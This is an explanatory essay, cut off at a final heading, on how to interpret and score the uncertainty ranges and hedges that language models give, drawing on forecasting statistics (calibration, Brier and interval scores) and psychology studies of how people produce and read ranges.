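# What an AI's stated ranges and hedges should mean, and how to hold it to that

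## What a range or a hedge claims, and when the claim can be checked

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often express uncertainty with a range or a hedge. A range, which statisticians call an interval, gives a lower and an upper value for an unknown quantity. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "possibly", that signals doubt. Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts have used both for decades, and statisticians have developed good ways to check such statements against what happens. Those methods all need a probability, though, and AI models often give a range or hedge without one.

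In an example from *QuantSightBench*, a test of how well language models forecast numbers, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027. The model gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and, without being asked, a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The low end corresponded to a decline like the one Quebec's statistics institute projects, and the high end to a continuation of the recent trend. The model gave no probability that the true figure would fall within that range.

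When a model calls a range "plausible", readers may interpret it differently. One might expect the truth to fall inside the range nine times in ten. Another might see the range as the middle of the possibilities, with an even chance of a miss. A third might treat the two ends as scenarios with no probability attached. For example, *Population projections up to 2051 revised downward for Québec and its regions* (Institut de la statistique du Québec, 2025) projects that the province will lose about 80,000 people (0.9%) by 2030, mostly because of an expected fall in temporary immigration. A projection like this works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, but it doesn't establish how probable those assumptions are.

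The official 2027 figure should appear around January 2028, since Statistics Canada published the figures for 1 July 2025 the following January, in *Canada's population estimates* (2026). The 2027 figure will be preliminary and later revised, so a careful bet would have to specify which version counts. The development agency Québec International lists the metropolitan area at 4,597,837 people in 2025. A loss of about 78,000 would take the population below GPT-5.1's range, while getting above it would need growth of roughly 3.9% a year. Actual growth was 0.5% in the latest year and 2.4% in the year before. A result above the range therefore looks very unlikely, and one below it less so. These figures help predict the outcome, but they don't settle what GPT-5.1's answer claimed.

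Suppose the 2027 figure comes in at 4.50 million, just outside the range. A 50% range should miss half the time, and a 90% range one time in ten. The miss is five times as probable on the 50% reading, so it is some evidence for that reading, but it doesn't rule out the 90% reading. A figure inside the range would be weaker evidence, favoring the 90% reading by less than two to one.

"Likely" has the same gap. If a model writes that the population will likely pass 4.6 million and it doesn't, that miss alone doesn't show the model was wrong, whether it meant 60% or 90%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and machines put uncertainty into words, cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. It also describes a theory in which such a word is true whenever the probability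 exceeds some threshold. Under that theory, "likely" sets only a minimum probability, so there is no single rate at which "likely" statements should come true.

### What a record of outcomes can show

We can learn little about a forecaster's ranges from one outcome, so we need to collect many. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for the population of each of ten invented towns, and says in advance that 90% of such ranges should contain the true population. That 90% is the coverage level. All figures in the table are in thousands of people.

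| Town | Range | True value | Width | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40–50 | 47 | 10 | yes |
| B | 110–130 | 133 | 20 | no |
| C | 20–26 | 22 | 6 | yes |
| D | 75–90 | 81 | 15 | yes |
| E | 200–240 | 236 | 40 | yes |
| F | 55–60 | 52 | 5 | no |
| G | 30–38 | 31 | 8 | yes |
| H | 150–170 | 165 | 20 | yes |
| I | 90–100 | 104 | 10 | no |
| J | 62–78 | 70 | 16 | yes |

Seven of the ten ranges contain the true value, so the observed coverage is 70%. Calibration is how closely the observed coverage matches the stated level, and here they differ by 20 percentage points. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are, and the average width here is 15,000 people. When a forecaster states probabilities instead of ranges, calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and sharpness means that the stated probabilities are far from an uninformative value such as the long-run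 average.

Is the 20-point gap damning? Not with ten ranges. A forecaster whose ranges really do have a 90% chance of success will score seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time. One whose ranges have only a 50% chance will score seven or more about 17% of the time. With 70 hits in 100, both readings are in serious trouble: each would produce a result that extreme less than once in ten thousand tries. (This assumes that the hits and misses are independent. Ranges for 100 Quebec towns that all rest on one guess about immigration could easily miss together, and then they amount to far fewer than 100 tests.)

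If the forecaster never stated a confidence level, the longer record still shows that the ranges contained the true value about 70% of the time, which is useful to know. But it can't show that the forecaster missed a stated level, because there wasn't one.

Even with a stated level, coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. Someone who wants exactly 90% can do almost as little work: for nine towns, answer "between zero and ten million people", and for the tenth, "between one and two people". The record will show perfect calibration and no knowledge whatever. (The language models in QuantSightBench erred the other way, with ranges too narrow for the level requested.)

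Less absurd forecasters can exploit the same weakness. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated weather in two steps, first a state of the atmosphere that an expert can observe and then random noise around it. Their ideal forecaster uses the observed state. Their "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same long-run spread every day. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the two looked the same on a standard check of calibration, but the ideal forecaster's 90% ranges would be about 3.3 units wide and the other's about 4.7. The narrower ranges are sharper. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

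They also borrow an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, one always aims too low, and one gives too wide a spread. Every forecast is flawed, but the flaws cancel almost exactly in the pooled record. Good calibration over a long record therefore gives less assurance about any particular range than it seems to.

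### Scoring a stated probability

Statisticians get around some of this by scoring each forecast separately, with a formula under which honesty pays. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. The classic one comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were choosing their numbers to suit the verification system. (Brier called this "hedging", confusingly for present purposes.)

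For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Say a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If it reports 0.7, it expects to score

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.9, its expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.25, where lower is better. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, the expected score is 0.21 plus the square of the distance between the report and 0.7, so any departure from the forecaster's real belief worsens the expected score. If the score used the distance between the report and the outcome without squaring it, the honest report would have an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have only 0.30, so forecasters would learn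 to overstate their confidence.

The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish wet occasions from dry ones, which calibration does not measure. Brier gives an example of ten actual rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts distinguished wet occasions from dry ones fairly well and scored better, at 0.19. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice those of the simpler formula.) The interval score evaluates ranges in a similar way, by adding a penalty for misses to the width.

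Words like "plausible" and "likely" can't be scored until someone assigns them a number. A reader can decide that "likely" means 70% and compute a Brier score, but that score partly measures the reader's choice of number. The score is even less informative if the model's developer picks the number after seeing the outcomes.

### Three questions about honesty

So far we have tested statements only against the world, which is one test of honesty among several. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguished a weather forecast's agreement with the forecaster's own judgment, its agreement with the observations, and its benefit to the people who use it. We can likewise ask whether a language model's range or hedge matches the world, whether it matches the model's own judgment, and whether the reader will understand it as intended.

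A model's stated uncertainty is calibrated if it matches how often its claims turn out to be true, and faithful if it matches the model's uncertainty by some internal measure. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure faithfulness. For each assertion in an answer, they estimate its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the answer. They then ask the model the same question 20 more times and take its confidence to be the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

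Suppose a model says flatly that a politician was born in 1961, but gives another year in eight of 20 further answers. Its confidence is then 0.6. A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "I think it was 1961", and readers took that to mean about 60% confidence, faithfulness would be close to 1. The calculation doesn't use the correct birth year. One could test the Montreal range the same way, by asking GPT-5.1 for its point forecast many times and counting how many forecasts fall between 4.52 and 4.96 million. However, stable answers are at best a rough stand-in for anything like belief.

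A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a model trained on conspiracy forums has absorbed a falsehood and repeats it every time. Stating the falsehood without a hedge is faithful to the model's internal confidence but badly calibrated. To be calibrated, the model would have to add "but I'm really not sure", which would misreport that confidence. A system can also be calibrated but unfaithful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Suppose its internal confidence is 0.9 for half of those answers and 0.3 for the other half. Then every stated confidence is off by 0.3, and a user can't tell the high-confidence answers from the low-confidence ones.

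*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those from a probe, a small statistical model that reads the larger model's internal activity. Answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The probe's average calibration error was less than half the model's (0.044 against 0.093). The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, and they also departed from information available inside the model. It is less clear whether they were unfaithful, because the researchers built the probe to predict correct answers, and it may extract a better estimate than any the model itself was using.

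Yona and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, because a model can't always detect its own errors but can in principle learn to report its own uncertainty. The errors it still states with real confidence would then be "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. This argument is reasonable for training, but outsiders will find faithfulness harder to verify than calibration. Anyone with a list of dated forecasts and outcomes can check calibration, while checking faithfulness requires repeated sampling or access to the model's internals, plus agreement on which internal measure counts. The term is also used inconsistently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for how well a stated confidence fits the actual outcome, which is close to what most researchers mean by calibration.

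A statement can match both the world and the model's confidence and still mislead, because readers may interpret its words differently. Suppose a model uses "possible" only for things it thinks have about a 40% chance of happening, and they do happen 40% of the time. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 80% will still be badly wrong. A model can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the gap varies with the subject. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, though the two were equally common. One explanation is that listeners suspect the speaker is politely softening bad news, so they adjust the chance upward.

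## What people mean by a range with no stated level, and how others read it

People gave one another ranges without probabilities long before chatbots did. "Four to five hours" is an ordinary answer to a question about a long drive, and hardly anyone asks how often such answers turn out right. People could still share an unspoken convention. If everyone understood that a casual range should contain the true value about half the time, we could test such ranges against a record of outcomes. Psychologists have studied how often people's ranges contain the truth and what other people conclude from them.

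### Casual ranges and "95%" ranges

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. They told one group to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. For each question, people in this group marked one interval on whichever of several printed scales felt comfortable. The scales for the date of the first transatlantic flight ranged from a single block covering the whole period, through centuries and decades, to single years. A second group had to give a low and a high value and be 95% confident that the true answer lay between them. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

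| Instruction | Ranges containing the truth | Typical width | Widening needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if to a friend | 55% | 11.4 | 9 times |
| 95% confident | 43% | 13.2 | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 45% | 12.9 | 15 times |

(The widths mix years, miles and other units, so they only serve to compare the groups.)

The 55% slightly overstates people's accuracy, because those who knew nothing about a question could mark the top scale, which always contained the answer. People did this 16% of the time. Without those answers the figure is 46%, about the same as in the other groups. The instruction to be 95% confident had almost no effect. The ranges were not significantly wider than the ones people gave to an imaginary friend, and more than half of the remaining answers were wrong, when 95% confidence allows one in twenty. None of the 43 people in that group reached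 95%.

This was an extreme case of a familiar result. In an experiment first circulated in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time. The ranges contained it 58% of the time. They also asked for ranges that should contain the truth half the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (Gelman, 2025) quotes their finding that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside, which means the ranges contained the truth about 33% of the time. The students widened their ranges when the stated level went up, but not nearly enough. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a 98% range should be about 3.4 times as wide as a 50% range. The students' coverage implies that their 98% ranges were only about 1.9 times as wide.

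Other groups didn't widen at all. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews an experiment in which software developers estimated how long various tasks would take, and their ranges were equally wide whether the target was 50%, 75% or 90%. In another experiment he describes, people's ranges were too narrow for a target of 90% but not for 60% or 30%. That is roughly what one would expect if people have a habitual width that catches the truth about half the time, and give it more or less regardless of the level requested. Expertise doesn't obviously help. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers who gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries, and caught the truth between 38% and 58% of the time. (The managers may still have known more than outsiders. Someone with smaller errors who also gives narrower ranges can end up with the same hit rate.)

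Gelman, a statistician, proposes correcting for the habit rather than trying to break it. He would start with a range that seems reasonable, without thinking about probabilities, and assume that it has a one-in-three chance of containing the truth, as in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. Stretching that range by about 1.5 gives a 50% range, and tripling the 50% range gives a 95% range. He tried the first stretch on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, using a logarithmic scale because yardage can't be negative. His initial range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards became 13,000 to 150,000. Both ranges contained the answer, 89,214.

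The stretch to 50% is plausible, though Alpert and Raiffa warned that people and questions vary a lot. The stretch to 95% is much less plausible. Under a normal distribution, Yaniv and Foster's "95%" group would have needed ranges about 3.5 times as wide to get from 43% to 95%. In fact the median person needed ranges 17 times as wide, and everyone needed at least 5 times. The errors evidently had very long tails, with most guesses near the truth and a few wildly off. If someone puts the U.S. population at 200 to 260 million, stretching that range by 3.5 gives about 125 to 335 million, which is at least possible, but stretching it by 17 puts the lower end at minus 280 million. Knowing that a forecaster's ranges hold 43% of the time therefore doesn't tell us what their 95% range would look like.

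### What the width of a casual range conveys

A casual range may signal how large an error the speaker expects, rather than claim that the truth is almost certainly inside it. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, proposed that people use the coarseness of an estimate in this way. For example, a speaker who thinks a guess could easily be ten years off will answer in decades. Yaniv and Foster also compare two people who both arrive for a meeting at 5:15, one having promised to come at "5:00 pm" and the other at "fivish". They are equally late, but the first seems later because he committed himself to more precision.

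To test this, they divide the error by the width of the range. The ratio is |t − m| / g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987. The midpoint of "120 to 140" is off by 29, which is about one and a half widths. The midpoint of "130 to 132" is slightly closer, off by 28, but that is 14 widths, so the narrower range is far worse by this measure.

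In the 1997 experiments, the width of a range was a good guide to its error, with an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the group. In the conversational group, 80% of the true values lay within about one and a half widths of the midpoint, and fewer than 2% lay more than ten widths away. For example, when someone gives a ten-year range, the true date often falls outside it but is seldom more than a century away.

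The hit rates for each printed scale support the same conclusion. Yaniv and Foster compared them with the rates people would have achieved by using a single scale for every question.

| Scale | Ranges containing the truth | If people had used this scale throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

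People kept the fine scales for questions they knew something about, and their hit rate stayed around one half at nearly every level of precision. If they had picked scales at random, the fine ones would have failed nearly every time.

### A formula with a hidden coverage level

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had already offered an explanation, from the listener's side, for why the figure is one half and not 90%. In one of their studies, people saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the correct answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose "140–150", which was wrong. A range as wide as 50 to 300 is likely to be right, but it gives the listener almost no information.

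From three studies in which people ranked estimates, the 1995 paper concluded that preferences follow a sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one for informativeness. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, reproduce the formula. Writing k for the weight on informativeness, it is

L = |t − m| / g + k ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a lower L is better. Widening a range shrinks the first term and raises the second. (The formula favors "140–150" in the United Nations example whenever k is above about 0.42.)

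Now consider a speaker who doesn't know t and wants the lowest expected L. Let E be the expected absolute error, the average distance between the truth and the midpoint. The speaker has to choose g to minimize E/g + k ln g. The slope of this expression is −E/g² + k/g, which is zero when

g = E / k.

So the best width is the expected error, E, divided by k. A speaker with k = 1 gives a range as wide as the error they expect, and a speaker with a smaller k gives a wider one. Although the formula doesn't include a probability, k determines the range's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true value. For a normal distribution, E is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the range extends 0.4/k standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, and a standard normal table gives the coverage.

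| k | Best width, in standard deviations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 4.7 | 98% |
| 0.24 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 0.59 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.74 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 31% |

A k of 0.74 best fitted the preferences in the 1995 paper. If errors follow a normal distribution, a speaker who wanted to please those listeners would give ranges that contain the true value about 41% of the time, close to the 43% to 46% in the 1997 experiments. The match is partly luck, because real errors have longer tails than the normal distribution. With the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the same k gives 49%. Still, the formula explains how people could produce ranges with a fairly steady hit rate without thinking about one.

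Coverage stays steady because the penalty for width is logarithmic. With ln g, the best width is proportional to the expected error, so a speaker who is twice as unsure gives a range twice as wide. If the penalty were k times g, the best width would grow only with the square root of the expected error. Coverage would then fall as the speaker became less sure, which is when a listener most needs the range to contain the true value.

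There is some evidence for that less convenient version. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students what they would pay for forecasts of a stock price that differed in width and accuracy. A penalty proportional to width fitted the answers at least as well as a logarithmic one. The students would also pay about $4 more if the range contained the final price, apart from any effect of the size of the error. The 1995 formula doesn't include this premium, and adding it changes the hidden level a great deal. With a premium of that size and the students' estimated dislike of error and of (logarithmic) width, the most valuable range under a normal distribution has about 94% coverage. A small sample of imaginary purchases can't establish that figure, but it shows how much the hidden level depends on whether listeners give credit for a near miss.

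Published forecasts show no common level either. The U.S. Department of Agriculture has issued price ranges for crops and livestock without saying how probable they were. Isengildina and Mattos report that its ranges for livestock prices one quarter ahead, from 1982 to 2002, contained the actual price 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. The corn ranges contained it 36% to 82% of the time, depending on the month of the forecast, and the soybean ranges 59% to 89%. Farmers who expected the soybean ranges to be right as often as the hog ranges would have trusted them far too little.

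### What readers imagine inside a range

To use a bare range in a decision, readers have to assume how likely the truth is to fall inside it and which values inside are more likely than others. Suppose someone wants the chance that Montreal's population will be below 4.6 million in 2027, and has only GPT-5.1's range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. If the range is the middle 90% of a normal distribution, the chance is about 15%. If it is the middle 50%, the chance is about 33%. If every value in the range is equally likely and nothing outside it can happen, the chance is 18%.

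*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which readers differed substantially in the distribution they saw behind a range. Some saw a rough bell curve and others didn't, and more numerate readers were more likely to see one. Adding a best estimate to the range also made readers more likely to see a bell curve, and a simple graph reduced the disagreement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people's prior beliefs about climate change or U.S. gun laws affected the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range on those subjects.

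Stating a coverage level doesn't remove the problem. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, told 200 students the average annual rainfall in four invented towns, with a different range for each. One town had a 95% chance that a year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of the average. The others had a 90% chance for 10 inches, 75% for 7 inches and 60% for 5 inches. All four ranges describe nearly the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. The students then estimated, quickly and without calculating, the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86% for all four towns.

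The students' average estimates were fairly accurate with the 60% and 75% ranges but too low with the 90% and 95% ranges, especially for 6 and 9 inches. Rinne and Mazzocco fitted a normal curve, a more pointed curve and a flat distribution to each student's answers. The flat distribution fitted best for 32 of the 194 students with usable answers when the range was at 60%, and for 94 when it was at 95%. Students who apparently saw the 95% range as flat underestimated the chance of being within 6 inches by 20 percentage points on average. Each fit used only three answers, so the classifications of individual students are rough, but the trend across levels is strong.

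A very wide range seems to draw attention to its edges. People have little experience of rare outcomes, and may not realize how improbable the values near the edges are. Students with the highest mathematics scores were more likely than others to give answers that fit a normal curve in some conditions, which agrees with Dieckmann and colleagues, but with the 95% range about half of them gave answers that fit a flat curve. This evidence suggests that the 95% range scientists favor is a poor choice for readers who want to know what will probably happen, and that a range nearer 60% or 75% would serve them better.

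### Does a wider range sound more certain or less?

Suppose one team of scientists predicts warming of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees and another predicts 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. Any outcome in the narrower range is also in the wider one, so the wider prediction must be at least as likely to come true. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which 923 people in Britain, Norway and the United States compared pairs like this. When asked which prediction conveyed more certainty, people mostly chose the narrow range. When asked which was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range, 25% chose the narrow one, and most of the rest said the two were equal. (Teigen writes in a review that a majority chose the wide range, which doesn't match the original figure.) Across both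 kinds of question, 45% of answers linked certainty with narrow ranges and 26% with wide ones.

In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained two ideas to 105 students in Oslo: a wide range leaves the outcome more uncertain, and a wide range is more certain to be correct. The students found the first idea more intuitive, though by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Both ideas are true, and "certain" can refer to either, so favoring the first isn't simply a failure to see the logic.

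Løhre and Teigen (2017), in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*, came close to testing what probability people assign to a range stated without one. In some of their experiments, people saw forecasts of different widths and filled in the missing probabilities, and in others they saw probabilities and filled in the ranges. Some people gave wide ranges higher probabilities, as logic requires, and others gave them lower ones. The logical pattern was somewhat more common when people compared a wide and a narrow forecast side by side, and the opposite pattern was slightly more common when each person saw only one. Someone who reads a single range in a chatbot's answer also has no second forecast to compare it with. But the forecasters in these experiments were people, usually invented experts, and readers may not make the same assumptions about a machine.

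Readers may hardly notice how wide a range is when they have nothing to compare it to. Van der Bles and colleagues told people that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed, with a "minimum" of 1,413,000 and a "maximum" of 1,555,000. People who saw the range rated the number as more uncertain than people who saw only the estimate. In a second experiment, the researchers halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold. The change in width was statistically large. The original was a 95% range, so under a normal distribution half the width would cover about 67% and twice the width more than 99.9%. (The paper swaps these two levels.) Calling the ends of a 95% range the minimum and maximum can't have helped, since it suggests that nothing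 lies beyond them.

### After the outcome is known

Readers treat the ends of a range rather like a minimum and maximum, even when the forecaster has said otherwise. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 250 Americans to judge two geologists who had predicted how far a lava flow would extend. Both geologists thought 30 kilometers most likely, but one gave a range of 25 to 35 and the other 5 to 55. Before the eruption, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought he used the more advanced models. After learning the outcome, participants rated each forecast's correctness on a scale from 1 to 7. When the lava reached 45 kilometers, the narrow forecast scored 3.2 and the wide one 5.3. The wide forecast scored 5.5 when the lava reached 55 kilometers, the edge of its range, and its score fell only at 65 kilometers,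 to 4.1.

Teigen and colleagues then stated the levels. One geologist said with 50% probability that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 kilometers, and the other said with 90% probability that it would extend 2 to 9. Both forecasts could describe the same beliefs, and the first geologist expected to be wrong half the time. With the levels stated, 87% now chose the wide range as the more certain forecast. But the levels did little to stop people from faulting the 50% range when it missed. For floods of 2, 3, 8 and 9 kilometers, which only the wide range included, the wide forecast scored 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. In a third experiment, half of the Norwegian students saw levels of 70% and 90% and half saw none, which made no detectable difference to how correct they thought the forecasts were.

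Where the outcome fell inside the range barely affected people's ratings of the forecast. In one case, one hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise 40 centimeters and another predicted 20 to 60. The single number was rated 6.5 when the lake rose 40 centimeters but only 3.6 when it rose 60, while the range went only from 5.7 to 5.2. The range's rating fell to 4.2 when the lake rose 70 centimeters, which was outside it. Wording could reduce the drop in ratings when the outcome exceeded the forecast. When a forecaster said that the water "can" rise by 60 centimeters, people still rated the statement 5.7 after a rise of 70.

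These results seem to clash with the United Nations example, where people preferred the narrow range that missed the true number, but the studies asked different questions. Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each one was. A range of 50 to 300 countries is also close to useless, while 2 to 9 kilometers of floodwater might still help someone decide whether to move the furniture. Together, the studies suggest that a narrow range makes a forecaster look more expert at first but more likely to look wrong once the outcome is known.

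### The defense of narrow ranges

Yaniv and Foster defend people who give narrow ranges. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation expect each other to be informative as well as truthful. A forecaster who says next year's inflation will be "2 to 20%" will almost certainly be right, but nobody will ask them again because the range is too wide to be useful. Listeners also judge how informative a range is immediately, but can judge its accuracy only later, if ever. On this view, a narrow range is a cooperative answer, and marking it as a failed 95% range is a mistake.

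According to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), a person who knows a fair amount can find a range that is both narrow enough to be worth saying and wide enough to be confident in, while a person who knows little has to give up one or the other. In their experiments, people who knew little often gave up confidence, even though they could make the range as wide as they liked. When "don't know" was an available answer, people could use it to avoid this choice. Some overly narrow ranges may therefore come from questions that give people no acceptable way to decline.

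The obvious reply is that someone who asks for a 90% range has already said how they want the trade-off made. The listener has chosen k, and the speaker shouldn't substitute another value without saying so. If an honest 90% range is too wide to be useful, it shows the listener that the speaker doesn't know enough, which may be the most important thing to learn. An engineer who wants to know how much water a dam must hold back gains nothing from a range that the speaker has narrowed to be polite.

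Speakers don't always believe the confidence levels attached to their own ranges. Rinne and Mazzocco describe an experiment by Teigen and Magne Jørgensen in which people set ranges at a given level, such as 90%, and then estimated how often those ranges would contain the truth. Their estimates were much lower, around 50% for example. They were therefore less overconfident than their ranges suggest, but the level attached to the range didn't match their own judgment, which is a failure of faithfulness as well as calibration. A more innocent explanation is that many people don't connect a range's level with its width. If a wide range feels uncertain to them, as it did to many of Løhre's participants, a request for more certainty gives them no clear reason to widen it.

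The reply seems right for ranges with a stated level, because social norms explain why people miss the level but don't change what they promised. The defense is much stronger for ranges with no stated level, since the speaker didn't promise one, but it doesn't give speakers and readers a shared convention. Even among students answering the same questions as if to a friend, the middle half of individual hit rates ran from 41% to 67%. Readers also count any miss against the forecaster, including the misses expected from a well-calibrated 50% range.

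Løhre and colleagues suggest giving two ranges, a narrow one that is more informative and a wide one that is more likely to be right. They worry that this would complicate an already complicated message. It would, but if the forecaster stated the level for each range, readers could see how much narrower the range is at the lower probability, and could test both against a record of outcomes.

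## How the interval score rewards an honest range

When a forecaster states a coverage level, we can do more than count hits. We can score each range separately, as the Brier score allows for a stated probability. The usual tool is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back at least to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

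score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d.

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, 1 − α is the coverage level, and d is the distance from the true value to the nearer end if the range misses, or zero if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Gneiting and Raftery reverse this by putting a minus sign in front.) For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. That figure is 4 for a 50% range and 100 for a 98% range.

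In the earlier example of ten invented towns, three of the ten ranges missed, by 3,000, 3,000 and 4,000 people. The widths of all ten add up to 150,000 people. At the 90% level, the average score is (150 + 20 × 10)/10, or 35 in thousands of people. Making every range 30% wider around the same midpoint would have improved the average to 29, so the ranges were too narrow for that level. If the forecaster had meant them as 50% ranges, the average would be 19. Making them 20% narrower would have improved it to 17.4, so they were too wide for the 50% level.

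### Why the honest ends score best

The interval score is a proper scoring rule, and a little calculus shows why. Let f be the probability density that describes the forecaster's beliefs, and let F(x) be the probability it gives to values up to x. The expected score is

E(l, u) = (u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − x) f(x) dx + (2/α) ∫ (x − u) f(x) dx,

where the first integral covers values below l and the second covers values above u. Differentiating with respect to each end gives

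∂E/∂l = −1 + (2/α) F(l) and ∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) (1 − F(u)).

Both first derivatives are zero when F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2. The second derivatives, (2/α) f(l) and (2/α) f(u), can't be negative, so this is a minimum. For a 90% range, the forecaster does best by reporting a lower end that it thinks has a 5% chance of being too high and an upper end that it thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. These are its 5% and 95% quantiles.

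The same reasoning works without calculus. Raising the lower end by one person always takes one unit of width off the score, but adds a penalty of 20 units if the truth is lower still. The change improves the score on average as long as the chance of the truth being lower is under one in 20.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about a city's population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000 people, and someone will score its range at the 90% level. The figures below are in thousands of people.

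| What it reports | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its 50% range | 135 | 597 | 732 |
| Its 90% range | 329 | 84 | 413 |
| Its 99% range | 515 | 6 | 521 |

Both kinds of dishonest range worsen the expected score, and here false confidence worsens it far more than excess caution. The trick of answering "between zero and ten million people" for nine towns out of ten also fails, because each of those answers adds ten million to the penalty. Thomas Hamill, the meteorologist with the three students, and his colleague Daniel Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% ranges in 1995. They saw no obvious way to game it, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that they were mathematically right.

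An honest range gives forecasters the best score they can expect given their beliefs. An honest forecaster with poor information will still score badly, so a bad score isn't evidence of dishonesty. The incentive also depends on the forecaster knowing the coverage level in advance and having some stake in the score. For a language model, that could mean using the score as a reward in training.

A fixed penalty for each miss, however large, encourages false precision when uncertainty is greatest. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) explains this problem, known as Casella's paradox. Suppose a forecaster gains one point for a hit and loses one point per million people of width. With a standard deviation of 100,000, an honest 90% range scores 0.9 − 0.33 = 0.57 points on average. With a standard deviation of 300,000, it scores 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, so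 the forecaster would do better to name a single number, which is certain to miss but scores zero. Under the interval score, doubling the forecaster's uncertainty doubles both the best width and the expected penalty but doesn't change the coverage of the best range.

### Ranking two ranges takes a level

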